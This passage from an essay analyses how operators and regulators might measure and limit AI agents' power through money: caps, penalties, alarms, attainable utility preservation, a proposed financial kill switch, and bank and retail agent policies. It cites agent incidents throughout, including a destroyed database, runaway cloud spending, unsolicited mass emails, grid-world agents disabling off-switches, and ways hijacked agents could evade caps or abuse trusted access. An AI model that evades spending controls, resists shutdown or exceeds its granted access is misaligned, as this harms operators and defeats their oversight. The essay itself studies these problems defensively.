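*AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, published by the security expert Bruce Schneier in September 2026, is evidence for both sides. It contains an email whose sender claims to be an autonomous Claude agent with $4.75 in a wallet and 24 hours to turn it into $10. By the sender's account, many websites blocked it as a bot, and payment services would have paid out too late. It could join a job market for AI agents, but the only job it could have finished in time required a stake of $13.27 for a prize pot of $10.50.

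More money would have helped with the job market, as Denton would expect. It would have helped less with the websites, unless the agent could have paid a person to get past their checks. The agent reached Schneier, a well-known writer, and his many readers with a free email. The story may not be true. When a reader suggested that a human might be posing as an AI, Schneier replied "Possibly", but added that the emails read like AI writing.

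The claim is weakest for agents that already work inside an organisation. The PocketOS agent bought nothing, so cutting off its access to money wouldn't have saved the database. One company's outage may not reach what Denton means by a meaningful scale, but an agent with similar access to a large bank's or hospital's records could presumably affect far more people in about the same time.

Denton might answer that the AWS login was itself a form of financial access, since it let the agent run up a bill. That seems reasonable, and it would make the claim consistent with that case. But "financial access" would then cover a large share of ordinary business logins, and the card network would have no record of the spending until AWS charged the operator a day later.

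The smart contracts pose a different difficulty, because an agent that begins with almost no money might be able to steal some. Denton reasonably replies that stolen tokens are hard to spend on staff or premises without going through an exchange, which can refuse them. This would limit what the thief could do next, but the owners would still have lost their tokens.

Denton is probably right about an agent on its own that wants to run a factory, but wrong about one that wants to wreck a factory and already has the passwords. Destroying things tends to be cheaper than making them, and an agent inside a company can use staff, servers and a reputation that the company has already paid for. Companies give their agents logins to make them useful, so agents with this kind of access are unlikely to be rare.

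### Pricing a mailing list

One way to account for capacities that have no price is to assign them one. Accountants sometimes value an asset at its replacement cost, which is what the owner would have to pay for a substitute. For an agent, this would be the amount it would need to spend to replace something it now gets for free.

Suppose a company lets its agent write to the 10,000 subscribers of its newsletter. Sending a message is practically free. If advertising costs $20 per thousand views, paying to reach the same number of people would cost

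10,000 ÷ 1,000 × $20 = $200

This is better than counting the newsletter as zero, and it passes the rise test because the figure doubles to $400 if the list grows to 20,000 people.

But the calculation prices views, and the agent presumably wants readers to do something. People who know and trust a sender respond differently from people who happen to see an advertisement. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 5 per cent of subscribers follow a link in the newsletter and 0.2 per cent of people who see an advertisement click on it. The newsletter then brings in 500 visitors, while $200 of advertising brings in 20. Matching the newsletter would take 250,000 views, at a cost of $5,000. More generally,

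Replacement cost = price per view × subscribers × (subscribers' response rate ÷ advertisement's response rate)

The $200 can also be too high. If only 4,000 subscribers open the message, the same number of views would cost $80 as advertising. Some messages even harm the sender. At $20 per thousand, the 300 emails from the AI Village agents would be worth $6, even though the agents lost permission to send more because of the project's unsolicited emails.

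The response rates depend on what the message asks people to do. If a company emails its customers that its bank details have changed, some of them will send their next payment to the new account. Hardly anyone would do so because of an advertisement, so no sum spent on advertising could replace the company's own email address for this purpose. An attacker who had hijacked the agent might well want to send such a message.

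How often the agent can use the list also matters. Weekly messages for a year would cost $10,400 as advertising, even at the original $200 each. An agent trying to keep its readers has to limit how often it writes, because people unsubscribe from senders who bother them. A hijacked agent might send a message even if it would destroy all the trust the company had built over ten years.

### Where no price exists

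Replacement cost works best for standard goods and services that somebody else is paying for, such as servers, office space and routine labour, because they have market prices and the principal often already has an invoice. The evaluator still has to decide what to replace. In the AWS case, the servers cost $6,531.30 at the original price and $1,894 after the reduction, but replacing the result would have cost about $5, the price of a server that could do the same work. The agent's power depends on the most it could have ordered, which none of these figures measures.

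For free things, the method gives a correct but not very useful answer. An agent that loses its copy of an open-source program can download another, so the replacement cost is zero however much the program helps it. Using the price of a similar commercial product would avoid the zero, but it would add the same amount for every agent that can download the program, so their ranking wouldn't change. The omission matters more for comparisons over time, because the release of a much better free tool makes many agents more powerful on the same day without changing any monetary count.

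Even when an agent's skill has a replacement cost, that cost can be a very poor guide to what the skill can do. Anyone with access to GPT-5 in late 2025 could have run it on the same 2,849 contracts for about $3,476. The price would have been the same if one of the flawed contracts had held $3 million. As AI models get cheaper, the replacement cost falls, but an agent with the skill can do just as much harm as before.

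Authority and trusted access usually have no price. Andon Labs could pay a human to manage the shop, but the salary would buy the manager's work. Luna couldn't use the same sum to buy back its authority if Andon Labs withdrew it. Criminals do sell stolen passwords, but the price depends on what buyers expect to gain and how likely they are to get caught. Pricing the damage, such as 30 hours of lost business for PocketOS and its customers, is useful for insurance, but it measures what other people could lose rather than the range of things the agent could achieve.

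Even where a replacement cost exists, the operator shouldn't add it to the agent's cash, because the agent can no more spend a newsletter than it could the market-report subscription. A separate list avoids the problem. For a company's agent, it might look like this, with invented figures for the servers and the colleague:

| Capacity | Closest substitute | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Company cloud account with an enforced cap | The same servers from another provider | $500 a month |
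| Two hours a week of a colleague's time | A temporary worker at $30 an hour | $60 a week |
| Newsletter with 10,000 subscribers | Advertising | $80 to $5,000 per message, depending on its purpose |
| Open-source software | Another free copy | $0 |
| Skill at finding flaws in software | Another copy of the model | The running cost, with test results beside it |
| Password to the payroll | None | No price |
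| Authority to dismiss staff | None | No price |

For a capacity that has no price, the operator should write out "no price" and list what the agent could do with it. If the cell were left blank, the payroll password would count for less than two hours of a temporary worker's time.

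## Using a monetary measure to limit or penalise an agent

An operator can use a monetary measure to control the part of an agent's power that depends on money, though no such measure reflects access to the payroll password. A payment system can enforce a cap from outside the agent. A developer can build a penalty into the agent's goal so that it prefers plans involving less money. The measure can also trigger a human review of what the agent is doing.

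| | Cap | Penalty | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | An attempted payment, or all payments in a period | The rise in a monetary count that follows from the agent's actions | Payments or attempts that look unusual |
| Who enforces it | The wallet, bank or card issuer | The developer during training, or the agent's own planning software | The person who reviews the activity |
| How it fails | The agent uses another account or something free, or the cap is too low for the task | The agent keeps the count low while staying powerful, or the task is worth more than the penalty | False alarms hide the real ones, or the reviewer acts too late |

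A cap in the payment system works whatever the agent is trying to do, which makes it the best of these controls against hijacking. But it doesn't change the agent's reasons to seek money. An agent that hits a cap may look for another account, a supplier that gives credit, or a person who will pay.

A penalty is meant to give an agent a reason to spend less, but it can't block a payment. An agent that plans by comparing rewards will accept the penalty whenever the reward for the task is larger. A language model trained with a penalty may only learn a habit of spending little, which an attacker's instructions could override.

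One difficulty with alarms is that most of them can be false. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 payments a month, of which ten are fraudulent. An alarm that catches nine of the ten but also flags 1 per cent of the honest payments will produce about 109 alerts, and only one in twelve will be real. Another difficulty is delay. If a hijacked agent spends $500 an hour and the reviewer takes six hours to respond, the company loses $3,000. It therefore makes sense to combine an alarm with a higher cap, such as an alarm at $200 and a cap at $1,000, so that the company can't lose more than the cap if the reviewer is slow.

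### A penalty on money

A simple monetary penalty is

Adjusted reward = task reward − λ × max(0, M − B)

M is the monetary count after the agent acts, and B is the baseline it is compared with. The last term is the rise above the baseline, or zero if the count has fallen. λ (lambda) is the reward the agent loses for each dollar of that rise. If finishing a task earns 100 points and λ is 0.1, the agent loses 50 points for a $500 rise, and the task stops being worthwhile once the rise exceeds $1,000.

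The result depends heavily on which monetary count is used as M. Suppose an agent has $1,000 in a prepaid wallet and spends $900 of it on computing, advertising and freelance work that it can use at any time in the next year. Its balance has fallen by 90 per cent, so a penalty on the balance is zero. But if it would have spent most of the money on these things anyway, its power has barely changed. A penalty on total spending applies to the whole $900, so the agent loses 90 points.

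The next table compares this purchase with other events. Each row starts with the same $1,000 wallet, and the last three columns give the rise each penalty would apply to.

| Event | Effect on power | Balance | Spending authority | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys $900 of prepaid services | Barely changes | $0 | $0 | $900 |
| Wastes $900 on advertisements nobody sees | Falls | $0 | $0 | $900 |
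| Earns $900, which goes into the wallet | Rises | $900 | $900 | $0 |
| Swaps the wallet for a card with a $10,000 limit | Rises | $0 | $9,000 | $0 |
| Gets the password to the payroll | Rises | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Spending authority works best here because the password is the only thing it misses. Total spending is the worst measure of power because it penalises useful and wasted purchases equally and does not penalise a much bigger budget at all. It also penalises the booking agent for every train ticket it buys, even though buying tickets is its job.

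Measuring total spending helps close a loophole in a penalty on authority. An agent that starts with $1,000 and spends $900 on prepaid services could then earn $900 and bring its wallet back to $1,000. Its balance and authority would be no higher than at the start, but it would also have $900 of services. An operator could fix this by counting unused prepaid services at their purchase price, at least when there is an invoice. The measure would then stay at $1,000 after the purchase and rise to $1,900 after the earnings.

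All three penalties also make free methods more attractive. An agent that loses points for buying advertisements might instead send hundreds of unsolicited emails, which would not increase any measure of its spending.

### Penalising changes in what the agent can do

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method that Turner proposes, avoids money altogether. It penalises an agent for changing how well it could achieve a range of goals other than its task. For n such goals, the penalty for taking action a is

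Penalty = |Q₁(a) − Q₁(nothing)| + … + |Qₙ(a) − Qₙ(nothing)|

Adjusted reward = task reward − λ × Penalty ÷ Scale

Q₁(a) is how well the agent could expect to do at goal 1 if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Q₁(nothing) is how well it could expect to do if it did nothing now and then pursued the goal in the same way. Scale is usually the sum of the Q(nothing) values for all the goals, and dividing by it stops the penalty from depending on the units in which the goals are scored.

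Suppose the operator picks 20 other goals and scores each one 1 if the agent can achieve it and 0 if it can't. With $1,000 in cash, the agent can achieve 16 of them. If it buys the prepaid services, it can achieve only 15, because one goal needs $400 in cash, and the scaled penalty is 1/16, or about 0.06. If it instead obtains the payroll password, it can achieve three more goals, and the scaled penalty is 3/16, or about 0.19. AUP therefore penalises obtaining the password more than buying the services, whereas a penalty on total spending would be $900 for the services and zero for the password.

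AUP penalises losses of ability as well as gains. Turner includes gains because an agent that avoids shutdown stays able to pursue nearly every goal, so if only losses were penalised, it could resist correction without penalty. The monetary penalty, by contrast, counts only increases in the agent's balance, so an agent that gave its whole $1,000 to a stranger would not be penalised.

Turner tested AUP in five small grid worlds, where an agent could move in four directions or do nothing. The version that planned ahead with a perfect model of its world got the best result in all five. It avoided pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back in danger, and stopping a pallet on its way to a worker. An ordinary agent pushed the crate, hit the person and disabled the switch. The other goals didn't have to resemble anything the designer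 cared about. Turner generated them at random, and as few as five were enough.

This is encouraging evidence for the principle, but a company's systems are much harder to model than a grid. Turner later applied AUP to more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, but these still have nothing like customers, passwords or suppliers. Turner doesn't present AUP as a reliable way to prevent power-seeking. For an agent that works in an office, AUP needs much the same calculations as POWER, though for fewer goals. Money is easier to measure, but it is a reasonable substitute only if most of the goals depend on cash.

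### Choosing the baseline

Turner compares three baselines, and each has a counterpart for money. The starting-state baseline is the situation when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the situation that would exist now if the agent had never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline, which AUP uses, is the situation that would result if the agent did nothing at this step, given its earlier actions.

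Suppose an agent starts with $1,000. On Monday the company's regular transfer adds $500. On Tuesday the agent does its job and recovers a $300 refund, and on Wednesday it does nothing. With a daily penalty on its balance, the rises would be:

| Baseline | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | $500 | $800 | $800 |
| Inaction | $0 | $300 | $300 |
| Stepwise inaction | $0 | $300 | $0 |

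The starting-state baseline counts the company's own transfer against the agent, which gives the agent a reason to block the next one. In Turner's tests, an agent with this baseline stopped the pallet, interfering with a process that was already under way and unrelated to its task.

The inaction baseline doesn't penalise the transfer but penalises the refund again every day, so the agent would do better to recover the $300, collect its reward and then get rid of the money. Turner's agent similarly earned its reward for saving the vase from the end of a conveyor belt, then put it back on the belt to break, because a broken vase matched what would have happened if the agent had never acted.

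Stepwise inaction penalises the refund once. It also closes the loophole in the prepaid example, because earning $900 raises the balance compared with doing nothing that day, even if the balance only returns to its starting level.

A penalty based on a single-step comparison can understate delayed effects. In Turner's off-switch example, disabling the switch incurs a penalty of only 1, because an agent that does nothing now could still disable it at the next step. Comparing the action with actual shutdown would give a penalty of 250 at the discount rate in Turner's tests. Turner's solution is to simulate several steps of doing nothing after each choice and compare the results.

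A monetary penalty based only on an agent's current figures can miss spending power that the agent has arranged to receive later. If an agent applies for a credit card on Monday, its available credit does not rise that day. When the card arrives a week later, a stepwise baseline compares the result with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing that day. The card would have arrived anyway, so the penalty never applies to it. To penalise the agent for the credit, the operator would have to count it when the agent applies.

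### When the limit is too low

A very strict penalty makes the agent useless. In Turner's grid worlds, reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode, after which the agent could achieve none of its other goals. The scaled penalty for finishing was therefore also 1, which made the adjusted reward 1 − λ. The agent never finished its task when λ was above 1, and it began to cause side effects again when λ was very small. Turner suggests starting with a high λ and reducing it until the agent does useful work, which seems safer than starting low and raising it after the agent causes harm.

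The equivalent calculation for money is easy when the price is known. If booking a trip earns 100 points and the ticket costs $60, a penalty of λ points per dollar spent outweighs the reward once λ exceeds 100 ÷ 60, or about 1.67.

Caps fail more abruptly, since a booking agent with a $50 cap can't buy a $60 ticket at all. Staff who need to travel may then lend it their own cards, or raise the cap to some large number and forget about it. Either could leave the agent with more authority than a sensible cap would have.

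A company can at least estimate the cost of a low cap. Suppose a monthly cap of $6,000 leaves staff to book ten trips a month by hand, and each booking takes $15 worth of their time, for a total of $1,800 a year. Raising the cap to $7,000 would avoid this cost but let a hijacked agent take up to $1,000 more each time. On these figures, the higher cap is better unless the company expects at least two hijackings a year. However, this comparison counts only the company's own money, and an attacker might use the extra $1,000 to harm somebody else.

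Lowering an agent's spending cap may also improve safety less than it appears to. In the earlier example with four goals, cutting an agent's cap from $6 million to $6,000 removed none of its options, because everything for sale cost $5,000 or less.

### Denton's case for using the financial system

Companies can set caps and alarms on their own agents, but an agent without a responsible owner needs some other control. Denton points out that AI systems often run across several cloud services and countries, so there may be no single machine to switch off. Cutting off their access to payments could serve as a kill switch instead.

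Payments are easy to measure and block, and Denton argues that many of them pass through a few large institutions. Denton cites the political scientists Farrell and Newman, who describe how such institutions can observe what flows through a network and cut people off from it. Governments already use these powers to fight money laundering and enforce sanctions. Denton adds that enforcement needn't be perfect as long as it makes unwanted activity difficult enough.

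Denton lists five possible measures:

- compulsory registration of wallets that agents control
- stricter management of APIs, the interfaces through which software uses a service
- restrictions on what those wallets may pay for, or caps on the number or value of their payments
- systems that flag unusual payments by agents and refer them for review
- powers, prepared in advance, to deny service to agents in high-risk situations.

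The value caps and the flagging are larger versions of the cap and alarm above, and denying service is a cap of zero. None of the measures adds a penalty to the agent's objective, because a payment system cannot change that objective. Registration may be the most useful, because it would show regulators which wallets belong to the same owner.

People would keep their freedom to use money, while agents would have more restricted access. Denton calls this "reversible unhobbling". Unhobbling is the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's term for making a trained model more capable without much extra computing power, for example by giving it tools. Access to money is one such tool, and authorities could withdraw it if an agent proved dangerous or relax the rules if the fears proved exaggerated. Denton suggests that central banks could handle financial stability controls and consumer regulators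 could register wallets, or that a new authority could do the whole job.

The proposal is reversible, which is an advantage because nobody yet knows how strict the rules should be. Its weak point is probably detection, since a bank can see a payment but may not know that an agent made it. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in October that agents were entering accounts at large US banks with their users' logins, and that many banks couldn't tell whether a user had directed what the agent did. One executive said the bank also struggled to tell one agent from another. Compulsory registration wouldn't reveal an agent that logs in as its owner, and a kill switch for agents would either miss it or cut off the owner too.

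### Agents with cryptocurrency

An agent could hold a crypto wallet and make payments under a pseudonym, outside the banks. Denton argues that regulators can still monitor the exchanges where the agent would have to get ordinary money for staff and supplies. Denton also expects crypto networks to develop large central institutions, such as exchanges and stablecoin issuers, but accepts that decentralised systems may need new methods of control.

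In 2026 this reply looks strong for some purchases and weak for others. *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, published in August, explains that to become a customer in conventional finance, an agent has to get through account opening, identity checks and money-laundering checks, and somebody has to accept liability for it. In decentralised finance, where programs on a blockchain replace banks and brokers, an address controlled by a program can already transact without any of this. The chapter therefore predicts that agents will try out new kinds of transaction there first, but adds that this doesn't make decentralised finance safer.

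The part of Denton's reply about exchange points is weakest when buyer and seller are both content to use crypto. Through x402, an agent can already pay for data and online services in stablecoins. If it also earns stablecoins, it may never need to convert them. The seller might convert them later, but by then the agent has what it bought. This is a problem for Denton's case because one of the dangers in the post is an agent that buys computing power to copy itself, and a seller can deliver computing power online. An agent that needs a warehouse and a full-time workforce still faces the difficulties Denton describes.

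Denton's point about concentration has held up better. An agent that uses USDC depends on Circle, which can freeze the token at particular addresses. Dollar stablecoins are popular because few sellers want to be paid in a currency whose value fluctuates, and regulators can approach the companies that issue them. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer to approach, but an agent that uses them would have fewer places to spend them.

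### What banks and shops do now

Large US banks have imposed something close to a spending cap of zero on outside AI agents. JPMorganChase, Citigroup, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab all said within one week in October that such agents can't move customers' money, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Authorised services can still read balances. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, called letting in any outside agent "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan" (Dunya News, *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts*, 2026). Morgan Stanley has also blocked outside agents, although it says it hasn't seen any rogue ones.

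Safety is probably not the only motive. Schwab's chief executive, Richard Wurster, said the firm wanted control over "authentication and the experience", and PYMNTS notes that JPMorgan and Schwab are building their own AI products. The policy restricts other companies' agents, so it isn't a general objection to software moving money.

The block also works only if the bank detects the agent. If a customer shares a password and the payment goes through, the bank can't treat the payment as unauthorised, according to a banking source in Dunya News. The customer may then bear a loss that the bank's policy was supposed to prevent. An agent that a bank turns away may still have a card or a stablecoin wallet, so its total spending authority can be well above zero.

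On 21 October, Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) announced Agent Profiles, which the company planned to launch within a month. Each agent gets its own profile in the customer's account. According to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026), the customer can approve every purchase or let the agent buy within a limit, such as $50, $100 or $200, and can delete the profile at any time.

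*Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits* (Rijo, 2026) points out that Walmart didn't say whether the limit applies to each order, each day or each month. If the limit is $100, an agent that orders once a day could spend $100 in a 30-day month under a monthly limit, but $3,000 under a per-order limit.

The profiles should at least produce better records. When an agent shops at Walmart with a customer's login, its orders look the same as the customer's own, whereas purchases through a profile will appear separately. The agent also never receives the card number, so it can't use the card at another shop. But the limit covers only Walmart, and if the customer has other agents or accounts, somebody still has to work out the total. Amazon instead blocks outside shopping agents, including Meta's Muse.

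Cards designed for agents, such as Mercury's and Stripe's, can cover more shops at once. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks*, reports that the payments processor FIS has also endorsed virtual cards for agents, with spending limits, lists of permitted merchants and automatic expiry. Expiry usefully supplements a monthly cap, because a card that someone set up for a trial and forgot would otherwise get a new allowance every month.

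### Whether regulators have set value caps

Companies or their customers set all of these limits. It is less clear whether any regulator has set a value cap specifically for agents' accounts, though India has come fairly close.

In September 2026, the National Payments Corporation of India was preparing to let agents make small payments without approval for each one, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Preparing Framework to Let AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments* (2026). The agents would use the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), the country's instant payment network. A new protocol for these payments would build on Reserve Pay, an existing tool that lets a customer set aside money for several later payments. Apetrei (2026) reports in *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network* that banks limit each reserve to about $105 for up to 90 days.

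That would work as a cap on an agent if the reserve were its only source of money. But the limit wasn't designed for agents, and Apetrei's report says it might change for them. The agent's total could also exceed $105 if a customer could set up several reserves.

Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026) reported on 11 September that the payments corporation had put the protocol's planned launch on hold while it waited for clearance from the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank. The unresolved questions included how to protect users and who is liable when an agent goes wrong. Singapore's new guidelines on AI risk, which take effect in October 2027, are more about oversight than amounts. According to Cross, banks will have to keep an inventory of their payment agents, assess the risks and show that their boards supervise them.

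The Reserve Bank proposed a different kind of limit in November, in a draft on digital fraud. Business Standard's *RBI proposes greater customer control over digital payments to curb fraud* (2026) describes transaction limits that customers would set themselves, a "Stop Switch" that blocks money from leaving an account, and approval by a trusted person for large transfers. The proposal aims to stop fraud rather than to govern AI, and the customer would choose the limit instead of the regulator. But a limit on the whole account would presumably also apply to an agent that logs in as the account's owner, even if the bank didn't know about the agent. A limit low enough for an untrustworthy agent might also block the owner's ordinary payments, such as rent.
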